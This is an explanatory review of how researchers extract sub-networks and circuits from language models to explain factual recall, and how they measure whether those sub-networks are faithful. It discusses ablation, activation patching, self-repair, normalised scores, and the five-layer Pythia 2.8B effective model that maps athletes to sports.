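# Faithfulness of extracted sub-networks as explanations of factual recall in language models

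## What it means to extract a sub-network, and what would make it faithful

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. One of its standard problems is factual recall. A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", although the prompt doesn't mention basketball. The association must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and researchers want to know which weights supply it and by what steps.

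Researchers commonly keep a small part of a model, remove or freeze the rest, and test whether that part still gives the answer. If it does, the part is an extracted sub-network, which is a subset of the model's layers, attention heads, neurons, weights or connections that reproduces a chosen behaviour. A circuit is a set of components and connections between them that researchers claim carries out the behaviour. An effective model is a simplified model that researchers build from the trained model's own weights to perform one task, replacing the rest of the model with constants or removing it. One such model uses five layers of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to map athletes to sports.

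An extracted sub-network can answer correctly without showing how the full model arrives at the answer. Faithfulness is how well the sub-network reflects what the full model computes, and most of the difficulty is in measuring it.

### One fact on its way through a transformer

Take the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, put prompts of this form to Pythia 2.8B; they added "Fact:" because it slightly improved the model's performance. Pythia is a transformer, a stack of layers of the same design. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For simplicity, let each word and the colon be one token, which makes eight. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps a running vector at each position from the first layer to the last. This running vector is the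 residual stream. Every layer adds to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head working at "of" gives a weight to every position up to and including its own, passes the vectors there through a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at "of". Because heads don't use later positions, what the model computes at "Jordan" can't depend on the word "sport", which comes after it. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are the neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "of" into a score, or logit, for every token in the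 vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised account of how these parts recall facts about Michael Jordan. An attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". In an MLP layer at that position, the first matrix detects the combination of names, the nonlinear function suppresses spurious matches, and the second matrix adds associated facts, such as that he played basketball or was a Chicago Bull. Another head carries these facts to the end of the prompt. Beckmann acknowledges that names and facts do not correspond this neatly to single neurons in a real model.

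### The three-stage account of recall

Much of the evidence for this picture goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. On their account, early MLP layers assemble many attributes of the subject at its last token, here "Jordan". The relation, "plays the sport of", then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that position read the matching attribute from the subject's last token.

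To find the order in which information reaches the last position, they blocked that position from attending to chosen words, in windows of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. In their account, the last position therefore receives the relation before it reads out the answer from the subject.

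They converted the vector at the final name token into vocabulary tokens, as the model does after its last layer, and inspected the top fifty. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share fell by about 88% in GPT-2 when they set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position to zero. Doing the same to the attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

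To test the read-out, they checked whether the model's eventual answer was the top token in the update that an attention layer wrote to the last position. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. At the final name token, the attribute had ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads did more than copy an answer that already ranked first.

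By the same figure, almost a third of the prompts show no clear read-out by attention, and converting intermediate vectors into words is only an approximation, especially in early layers. Later work also found that the last stage is more complicated. In Pythia 2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found several kinds of contribution that add up. Subject heads attend to the name and raise the scores of its attributes whatever the question, so some still raise "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the athlete is. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of sports. When the prompt asks for Jordan's sport, the model answers "basketball" because these contributions all raise its score, though most of them could not produce the answer alone.

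This account may not apply equally to all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-based models but found factual associations more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based ones. The account is still the usual starting point, including for *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), which includes a preliminary step in which early attention layers gather the name's tokens into the last one.

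### Removing a component, or swapping it

All such claims depend on interventions and on how they are done. Consider an attention head late in the model that attends from "of" to "Jordan". We can measure the answer by the logit difference, which is the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "baseball". Suppose this difference is 6.0 on the Jordan prompt and the head contributes 2.0 of it. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Ablating the head means replacing its output with something else. For now, assume that no later component reacts to the replacement.

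| What replaces the head's output | Its contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the intact run | +2.0 | 6.0 |
| Zeros (zero ablation) | 0 | 4.0 |
| Its average over many athlete prompts (mean ablation) | +0.4 | 4.4 |
| Its value on "Fact: Babe Ruth plays the sport of" (resample ablation) | −1.8 | 2.2 |

So the measured effect of the same head on the same prompt is 2.0, 1.6 or 3.8, depending on the replacement. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found zero ablation noisy and used averages instead. Averaging erases what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant, for example that the answer should be a sport. Resampling has the advantage of using only values the head would produce on a real input. However, *Weight-sparse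 transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that swapping in values from other inputs made good scores easier to get but gave much less complete circuits than averages did. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents how much a circuit's score changes with such choices.

Resample ablation is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this direction noising. Here, it copies from the Ruth run into the Jordan run to test what breaks the answer "basketball". Denoising copies from the Jordan run into the Ruth run to test what restores that answer. If the logit difference on the Ruth prompt is −5.0, replacing the head's contribution of −1.8 with its 2.0 from the Jordan run raises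 the difference to −1.2, so the model still ranks baseball above basketball. The head is therefore not enough to restore "basketball", and it isn't needed to keep that answer either, since noising left the difference at 2.2.

Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. The Jordan and Ruth prompts name different athletes, but both ask for a sport. A relation head that raises the logits of all sports equally gives nearly the same output in both runs and cancels out of the logit difference. This experiment would therefore miss the head, even though it helps make a sport the top prediction. Chughtai and colleagues criticize earlier circuit studies on similar grounds.

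### Sufficient, necessary, complete

An extracted sub-network is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers remove or overwrite the rest of the model. It is necessary if the behaviour fails when they remove or overwrite the sub-network. It is complete if it includes every component that contributes to the behaviour, even backups that take over only when other components are removed.

These differ in a model with two components, A and B, where the logit difference is 6 when the fact reaches the output and 0 when it does not.

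| | Keep only A | Remove only A | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | 6 | 6 | sufficient, not necessary |
| Both components are needed | 0 | 0 | necessary, not sufficient |

In the top row, A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly but is an incomplete explanation, because B alone would also reproduce it. Someone who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. The bottom row resembles the head that brings "Michael" to "Jordan" and the MLP layer that responds to the pair, since neither is useful without the other. In both rows, only A and B together are complete.

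Successful denoising does not establish sufficiency in this sense. If someone copies the whole vector at "Jordan" from layer 10 of a Jordan run into a Ruth run and the model answers "basketball" again, layer 10 by itself might still do nothing useful, because the copied vector also contains the results of all the layers below. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this.

Papers also differ in how they use the term "completeness". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats it as the same property as necessity and measures it by how badly the model performs without the circuit. Wang and colleagues set a harder test, in which the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after any subset of the circuit's components is removed from both. In the top row of the table, the circuit that consists of A fails this test because, without A, the circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 6.

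To put sufficiency on a scale, researchers often use a normalised score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, define it as

(m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is a task metric such as the logit difference, C is the extracted part running with everything else ablated, and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model reaches 6.0, the part 5.0 and the empty model 1.0, because the ablated model still leans a little towards basketball. The score is (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8. Subtracting the empty model keeps the part from getting credit for that lean.

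The same formula works in reverse, when we ablate the part and keep the rest of the model. If the logit difference is then 4.0, the score is (4 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.6. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit would score 1 on the forward test and 0 on the reverse one. Here the part recovers 80% of the behaviour and the rest of the model recovers 60%, so what they recover must overlap.

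Scores can also exceed 1. If the part omits a component that normally suppresses "basketball", it might reach 7.0 and score 1.2. Whether that is better or worse depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues observe that people use "faithfulness" both for how much a part helps performance, where higher is better, and for how closely it matches the model, where 1 is best and omitting a suppressor is a fault. They therefore split the measure in two.

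In practice, the forward and reverse tests sometimes give different results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. On average, the circuits reproduced the full model's prediction almost exactly, with a score of 1.01, and 14 of the 16 scored at least 0.95. But removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold for only 11 of the prompts. For some prompts much of the probability remained, which suggests that the model has other routes to the same word.

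### Two claims under one word

A normalised score near 1 supports only the claim that the sub-network gives about the same outputs as the full model on the tested prompts, when everything else is ablated in the chosen way. Researchers often go on to describe the sub-network as the mechanism the model uses, but that is a claim about the intact model and needs separate evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this inference as a common error. If intervening on a set of components changes the output, that does not show that the output needed those components, or that no other set would have served equally well.

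Systems with the same outputs can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer, meaning that swapping in those heads' values from another prompt usually yields the other prompt's answer. In two instruction-tuned models that both recalled facts with 100% accuracy, the smallest set had two heads in one model and three in the other. Those models differed in size, at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. But on a different task, picking out the right name in a sentence, models that differed only in their random seed also needed either two or three heads, at nearly equal accuracy. These results show that matching outputs cannot establish that an extracted sub-network is faithful, though they compare whole models and so do not show that any particular extraction is wrong.

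The best-studied extraction shows that a circuit can match a model's output while lacking components the model uses. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit of 26 attention heads reached a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. A naive circuit that left out several groups of heads came within 0.1. But when they removed the same components from the naive circuit and the full model, the full model performed much better, so it was using something the naive circuit lacked. The 26-head circuit passed this test when they chose the components at random or by type, but fell short by as much as 3.09 when they searched for the most damaging sets.

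Even good circuits tend to fail stricter tests. Causal scrubbing replaces activations throughout the model with their values on other inputs, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the hypothesis about the circuit is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* studies models trained with most of their weights at zero, which should make circuits easier to isolate. Its circuits do well under mean ablation but are still "not fully faithful" by the standard of causal scrubbing.

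### Self-repair

One reason the two claims diverge is that other parts of a language model can compensate for the ablated ones. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took over. They called these "backup heads" and guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network.

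*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ruled out that guess as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout. The researchers gave the model factual recall prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", ablated one layer at a time, and compared every later layer's direct contribution to the top answer before and after. Typically, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing the invented head from the earlier example would lower the logit difference by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and ranking heads by ablation would place it far too low.

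In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. This self-repair was widespread but partial, and it varied from token to token, sometimes more than replacing what the ablation removed. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization rather than from backup components. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. A weak response to ablation is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the model stores the fact twice.

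Extraction makes this problem worse, because isolating a part means ablating everything else, which may itself switch on a backup. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, the output is y = x + f. Normally x carries the answer u, and f is a backup that gives 0 while x is intact and u otherwise. If we extract f by setting x to zero, f gives u. If the model with everything ablated gives 0, the normalised score is then exactly 1. The extracted part matches the full model on every input, yet contributes nothing when the full model runs undisturbed. We can detect this by measuring f's contribution in the intact run, but not by testing f in isolation.

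## Athletes and their sports: isolating five layers of Pythia 2.8B

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind isolated five layers of Pythia 2.8B that map athletes to sports. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, they tried to explain factual recall down to single neurons. They picked athletes because one part of a name is rarely enough to tell what a person plays, so the model has to look up the combination. By their own account, they mostly failed to explain the neurons, but they had much more success with the earlier step of narrowing the model down to a part small enough to study. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the circuit analysis one of the studies of factual recall he trusts most, while admitting that he is biased.

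They removed or simplified one part of the model after another and measured how often the rest still picked the right sport.

### The athletes and the prompt

The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database. They kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. This was the smallest model that could do the task for a large number of athletes.

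Each prompt began with the same solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The question followed on the next line, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In the second post, which covers the extraction, Google DeepMind explains that the example made Pythia much better at the task. Without it, the model assigned high probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. The team chose golf so that the example wouldn't favour any of the three sports.

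### Replacing half the model with a probe

To find the components that produce the answer, the team paired a prompt about one athlete, such as Tim Duncan (basketball), with one about an athlete who plays a different sport, such as George Brett (baseball). They ran the model on the Duncan prompt and replaced one component's output at a time with its output from the Brett run, but only in the sum that the final matrix converts into logits. Every other component still received the original Duncan output. This use of path patching measures each component's direct contribution to the answer, because later layers never receive the swapped output and so can't compensate for it.

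Relatively few components had much effect. The most informative were attention heads in the middle and upper layers, which mostly attended from "of" to the final name token. Otherwise, they usually attended to the start of the text or to the line break, where heads often attend when they have nothing to copy. The vector at the final name token must therefore already contain the sport. Head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20, counting both from zero) mattered most. It also writes to the final name token, and the next five most important heads get much of their effect from reading that output.

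This suggested a way to replace everything from layer 16 upwards with one formula. Let x be the residual stream at the final name token as it enters layer 16. If L16H20 attends only to that token, it adds Wx to the last position, where W is the product of the head's learned matrices for reading and writing. A word's logit is the product of the residual stream with that word's vector u in the final matrix. Leaving normalization aside, what the head adds to each sport can then be approximated by

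score(sport) = u(sport) · W(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of x over the athletes. The sport with the highest score is the prediction. We can multiply u and W in advance, which leaves one fixed vector for each sport. This is a linear probe, but nobody trained it. It comes entirely from the model's weights, apart from the average.

Subtracting the average removes any constant bias towards one sport. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average athlete scores 3.0 for football and 1.0 for basketball, while Jordan scores 3.2 for football and 2.9 for basketball. Without the subtraction, the probe would output "football", but with it, basketball scores 1.9 and football 0.2.

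The probe gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes, compared with 100% for the full model. So with half of the network removed, including all the heads that relay the answer, the probe was wrong for about 30 of the 1,500 athletes. The team attributes at least some of these errors to the probe always reading the last token of the name, while L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier one. They conjecture that the model identifies some athletes before the name is complete, for example after four tokens out of five.

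A more common method is to train a probe on labelled examples, which the team did for much of the project. A trained probe is quicker to set up, and by layer 6 theirs was already accurate on athletes outside its training data. But it may rely on a pattern in the vector that the model never uses. A probe built from L16H20 uses the directions that an important head reads, and it is harder to overfit because it needs no training. The choice of head still carries some risk. The team warns that if someone built a probe from every head and kept the most accurate one, it might have come out best partly by luck. They had first narrowed the choice by path patching.

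They also argue that, for their purposes, it hardly matters whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. They think Pythia's ability to turn name tokens into a sport would be worth reverse-engineering even if some parallel process mainly produced the answer, which they consider contrived and easy to check for. That is reasonable if the goal is to study an example of lookup, but it would leave a serious gap in an explanation of why Pythia outputs "basketball". Path patching helps fill that gap by showing that L16H20 contributes to the answer in the intact model.

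### Stopping at layer 6

The team next applied the same probe to earlier layers. It was already right about 90% of the time after layer 6, and its accuracy had mostly levelled off by around layer 8.

Reading an earlier layer in this way amounts to an ablation. Write the vector that enters layer 16 as x = h + r, where h is the vector after layer 6 and r is everything that layers 7 to 15 add to it. If we replace r with its average r̄, then

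x − x̄ becomes (h + r̄) − (h̄ + r̄) = h − h̄

Because the averages cancel, applying the probe to h minus its own average gives the same result as mean-ablating layers 7 to 15 at the final name token.

### Dropping the context and the later attention

If Pythia looks up Jordan's sport whenever his name appears, the words before the name should not matter. To test this, the team ran the model on only a start-of-text marker and the name. The probe did a little worse than with the full prompt.

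The team then mean-ablated the attention heads from layer 2 onwards. Most of these heads don't attend much to earlier parts of the name, and ablating them had only a slight effect. Ablating the attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic, as expected if those layers bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Finally, the team mean-ablated the MLP in layer 1 (MLP 1).

These are the accuracies when the simplifications accumulate:

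| What remains below the probe | Probe after layer 6 | Probe after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with the full prompt | about 90% | 98% |
| Name alone, no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without MLP 1 | 81% | 90% |

Stopping at layer 6 lowers the score by eight or nine points in every row. Removing the context and the later attention lowers it by four or five points in both columns, and removing MLP 1 lowers it by another four. The combined loss is nearly the sum of the separate losses, as we would expect if each removal mostly affects different athletes, though these totals can't confirm that.

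At 85% accuracy, about 225 of the 1,500 athletes are misclassified. Including MLP layers 7 to 15 corrects about 135 of these errors. The team believes that these later layers mostly boost a signal that is already there, rather than look up the sport from the name again. But if a layer multiplied all three scores by the same factor, their order would stay the same and no answer would change. To correct an answer, the later layers must use something that the three scores after layer 6 do not contain. This could be the name, other information about the athlete, such as that he plays in the NBA, or the sport itself in a form that this probe does not detect. The accuracies don't distinguish between these possibilities, so they don't establish that the lookup is over by layer 6 for every athlete.

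The choice of layer 6 was also partly a matter of convenience. The team says they could have stopped almost anywhere between layer 4 and layer 15, because the simplified circuit improved fairly continuously as they added layers, though the gains shrank after about layer 5. The model has no sharp boundary there, so five layers is a compromise between accuracy and size.

When the team replaced MLP 1's output in the full model with its output for another athlete, the logit difference changed little, but the simplified model loses four points of accuracy without MLP 1. Perhaps only the full model has other ways to supply what MLP 1 contributes. In the third post, Google DeepMind adds that MLP 1 seems to help the later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether they should extract a sport. The simplified model doesn't need this because its probe always chooses between baseball,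 basketball and football, even when given the name of a singer. So part of what MLP 1 does in Pythia could disappear without affecting these accuracies.

The heads above layer 16 also differ in ways that the single probe doesn't show. L19H24 is consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some baseball players. The team didn't look into what distinguishes these athletes. The probe reaches 98% without either head, so Pythia doesn't need them to identify the sport, but they suggest that it doesn't process all athletes in quite the same way.

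### Names as a sum of two vectors

The team also simplified the input for names of exactly two tokens, such as "Michael Jordan". This relies on an unusual feature of Pythia. The attention heads and the MLP in a layer both receive the vector that enters the layer, so the MLP doesn't receive what the heads add. MLP 0 therefore receives only the embedding of the token at its own position, which is the vector the model looks up for that token before the first layer. Its output for a given token is always the same, so replacing MLP 0 with a second table of embeddings would not change the model's outputs.

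Let E(token) be the ordinary embedding and M(token) the output of MLP 0. The attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy information from "Michael" to "Jordan". How much they copy normally depends on the two tokens, but the team froze these attention weights at their averages. Each layer's heads then apply a fixed matrix to whatever they copy, A₀ in layer 0 and A₁ in layer 1. With MLP 1 ablated, the vector at "Jordan" that enters layer 2 is

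last name: E(Jordan) + M(Jordan)

plus first name: A₀E(Michael) + A₁(E(Michael) + M(Michael))

plus a constant, which comes from the marker at the start of the text.

So "Michael" contributes the same vector to "Michael Jordan" and to "Michael Smith". The model can also distinguish Duncan as a first name from Duncan as a surname, because only first names pass through A₀ and A₁.

This sum then goes through MLPs 2 to 6, and the probe converts the result into three scores. The resulting effective model contains no attention that responds to the input. The final name token often gives some information about the sport, since some surnames belong to one famous athlete. But because the input is a plain sum, any knowledge about the particular pair of names has to come from the five MLP layers. The extraction is therefore useful for studying lookup, even where it leaves out things Pythia does.

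The effective model is right for 86% of the athletes with two-token names. This figure is not comparable with the 81% in the table, which covers names of any length, because two-token names may be easier. In a like-for-like comparison, freezing the attention weights had little effect on accuracy beyond that of ablating MLP 1.

The effective model is large relative to its task. Its five MLP layers have about 10,000 neurons each, or about 50,000 neurons for at most 1,500 athletes. Nanda and colleagues list this as a weakness of their analysis and guess that Pythia knows more than 50,000 facts in total. Most of what the five layers do is presumably unrelated to these three sports.

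### What the accuracies measure

The full model scores 100% because the team kept only athletes for whom Pythia gave the correct sport more than half of the probability. Since Pythia is right about all of these athletes, the percentage for each simplified model measures both how often it is right and how often it agrees with Pythia.

This makes agreement easier to achieve than on a mixed sample. A table of athletes and sports copied from Wikidata would also score 100%, though it has nothing in common with Pythia's mechanism. The athletes Pythia gets wrong, all of whom the filter removed, would provide a harder test. If Pythia mistakes a baseball player for a basketball player, a faithful effective model should make the same error, while the Wikidata table would not.

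Chance level also matters here. Someone who guesses at random among three sports is right a third of the time. If we count chance as zero and the full model as one, as in the normalised score, 85% becomes

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

and 81% becomes 0.72 in the same way. Even this is somewhat generous, because a probe on the surname alone would beat chance.

The filter also lets in some athletes whose sports Pythia hasn't learned. The team gives the example of a thousand such athletes. If the model guessed their sports at random, about 333 guesses would be right. Requiring 50% probability helps, since a model that hasn't learned an athlete's sport should spread its probability over several answers and fail the test. But it doesn't remove high-probability guesses that happen to be correct. The team suspects that cues in names, such as their cultural origin, help Pythia somewhat, although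 they think such patterns alone would give poor accuracy.

Later work on other facts suggests that the problem can be large. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked at 1,209 prompts from the widely used CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that someone with a Korean-sounding name is from Korea. For 365 prompts, they thought the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact, because few people look up the subject on Wikipedia. They then built separate sets of prompts for memorised facts, shortcuts and guesses for each of three models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. When the models had probably memorised the fact, the important MLP layers were in the middle of the network, as earlier studies had found. For shortcuts and guesses, late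 MLP layers at the last position of the prompt were critical.

Saynova and colleagues didn't study Pythia or sports, so we can't apply their proportions to the 1,500 athletes. Pythia could also make its guesses while processing the athlete's name. The 98% gives this some support, because a probe that ignores the late MLP layers at the end of the prompt should lose more athletes if those layers were indispensable for many of them. If Pythia does guess at the name, the five layers might reproduce a guess as easily as a fact. Lucky guesses would then barely affect the claim that the effective model agrees with Pythia, but they would weaken the claim that it recalls facts. Guesses may also be concentrated among the lost cases, in which case the 85% understates how well the effective model accounts for recall. One way to check would be to compare how well known the lost and retained athletes are.

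The team chose to measure accuracy instead of their usual metric, loss, which falls when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. They expected the heads after L16H20 mostly to amplify its output, which lowers the loss without changing which sport ranks first. For example, if the correct answer is basketball and the scores for basketball, baseball and football are 1, 0.5 and 0, the probability of basketball is 51% and the loss is 0.68. If a later head makes all three scores four times as large, the probability rises to 87% and the loss falls to 0.14, but accuracy stays the same because basketball ranked first already.

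This choice is sensible if the aim is to find where the sport comes from, but it means that the effective model doesn't explain how confident Pythia is, or why a sport ranks first among all possible next words. The effective model's probe compares only three words, whereas athletes were included in the dataset only if Pythia gave one of those words more than half of the probability over its whole vocabulary. Accuracy can also miss the effect of removing one of several contributions, because this often lowers the right answer's score without letting another answer overtake it. For this reason, the team also reported loss in later experiments on connections between the five layers.

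### Whether simplified models hold up on new inputs

A simplified model that agrees with the original on one set of inputs may not agree on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, which appeared in the same month as the athlete study. They trained small transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested at most ten deep. To predict the next closing bracket, a model must identify the most recent bracket that is still open. They simplified one attention head and compared the result with the original on three kinds of sequences: familiar patterns of opening and closing with different bracket types, unfamiliar patterns, and brackets nested more than ten deep.

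An attention head determines where to attend by comparing vectors. Friedman and colleagues compressed these vectors to the few directions in which the vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model made errors similar to the original's at shallower depths, but at depths 11 and 12 it often failed where the original succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified model would underestimate how well the original generalises.

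Another version, in which the head could attend only to its highest-scoring position, had the opposite problem. It matched the original closely except on the deepest brackets, where it was slightly more accurate and so made the original seem more accurate than it was.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in somewhat larger, four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head at a time, and the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For such names, simplifying a single head lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no visible gap.

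They suggest two explanations. The simplification depends on the inputs used to construct it, so it may omit features that weren't needed for those inputs. Some features that matter for unfamiliar inputs may also account for little of the variation among the vectors, so compression would discard them even if they occur in the data.

The first explanation could also apply to the athlete model. Its probe directions come from the weights, but the values that replace the removed attention, the frozen attention weights, and the averages that the probe subtracts all come from activations. For names that differ from the selected athletes, these averages may be wrong. It is hard to predict how much this matters. Friedman and colleagues found larger gaps where a model needs to use a particular feature precisely, and looking up an exact pair of names seems to be such a case. But their models were following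 rules that carry over to new inputs, and no rule gives the sport of an athlete the model has never come across. They also studied only small models, and expected that simplifying a whole circuit at once might have more dramatic effects.

More recent work has studied related problems in larger models, though not on factual recall. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of each of four tasks, such as adding numbers or saying which object is in which box. They extracted a circuit for each version from GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on other versions of the same task. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions did each circuit work on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. One circuit from Qwen2.5, for finding the first object in a list, had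 a normalised score of 0.93 on its own version and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. For continuing a repeated sequence, the circuits in every pair worked on both versions, so changing the prompt doesn't always make a circuit fail.

They also extracted a single circuit from a mixture of additions and questions about boxes. In Llama, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the circuits for the separate tasks. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. Almost all the connections in the mixed circuit also occurred in one or both of the separate ones. This supports the worry about guesses among the athletes. If Pythia recalls some sports and guesses others by a different route, a part of the model that reproduces both can still score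 highly, and we couldn't tell from the score that it combines two mechanisms.

According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit and a model can compute very different functions that give the same value for one input, so agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence. We have to compare them over the whole range of inputs the task covers. The athlete study compares the effective model with Pythia on many names, which is much better than one, but it uses only names for which Pythia was confident and correct.

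Faithfulness scores can even rank the worse circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that automated methods found for the same task, testing them on prompts not used in the search. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. For one method, when the researchers replaced the rest of the model with zeros, the better-scoring circuit in these pairs did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

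The athlete study did include some checks of this kind. Nanda and colleagues tested names without the rest of the prompt. They also trained probes for the sport on the effective model's layers and evaluated them on a fifth of the names, which they had kept out of training. To measure how much Pythia's early layers depend on context in ordinary text, they compared the residual stream at a token with what it would be if the model received only the last few tokens before it. Even in layer 0, the two were not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 but often below 0.95 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). Dropping the context is therefore an approximation, and it might be less accurate on text other than the athlete prompts.

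The researchers paired first names and surnames from the dataset to get names of people whom Pythia probably doesn't know, such as "Michael Duncan". They found that the MLP layers' outputs were smaller for these names than for known ones. They didn't report which sport the effective model picks for such names, or whether Pythia picks the same one. They also didn't report the effective model's accuracy on the athletes whom the filter had excluded, and they didn't vary the golf example. Nanda's review mentions only a few scattered projects that have built on the study.

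A simple next step would be to compare the two models on the invented names. Because "Michael Duncan" has no correct answer in the dataset, the effective model could score well only by matching Pythia's predictions, not by recalling the right sports.

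## Athletes and their sports: what the isolated layers do inside

The extraction showed that MLPs 2 to 6 of Pythia 2.8B can turn the sum of two name vectors into a sport. We have the input, the output and every weight in between, but we still lack an account of the steps, such as which neurons respond to "Michael Jordan" and what they add.

In the third post of its series, Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses about how the layers look up a pair of names. The team stated both in a strong form, which they didn't expect to be exactly true, to get predictions that could be proved wrong.

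### Single-step detokenization

A single neuron can detect a full name by computing

ReLU(michael + jordan − 1)

where "michael" is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, "jordan" is the same for the surname, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith, Keith Jordan or Keith Smith. Pythia's neurons use a smoother function called GELU, which can do this reasonably well too.

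Under the hypothesis, athletes share neurons, because using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful. For example, ReLU(michael + tim + jordan + duncan − 1) responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It also responds to Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and whenever it is active, it adds facts about both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. These errors do little harm if each athlete activates many neurons and each neuron covers a different set of athletes. All of Jordan's neurons then add "basketball", while the unrelated facts they add differ and mostly cancel out. Researchers call this superposition, meaning that the model represents more features than it has neurons.

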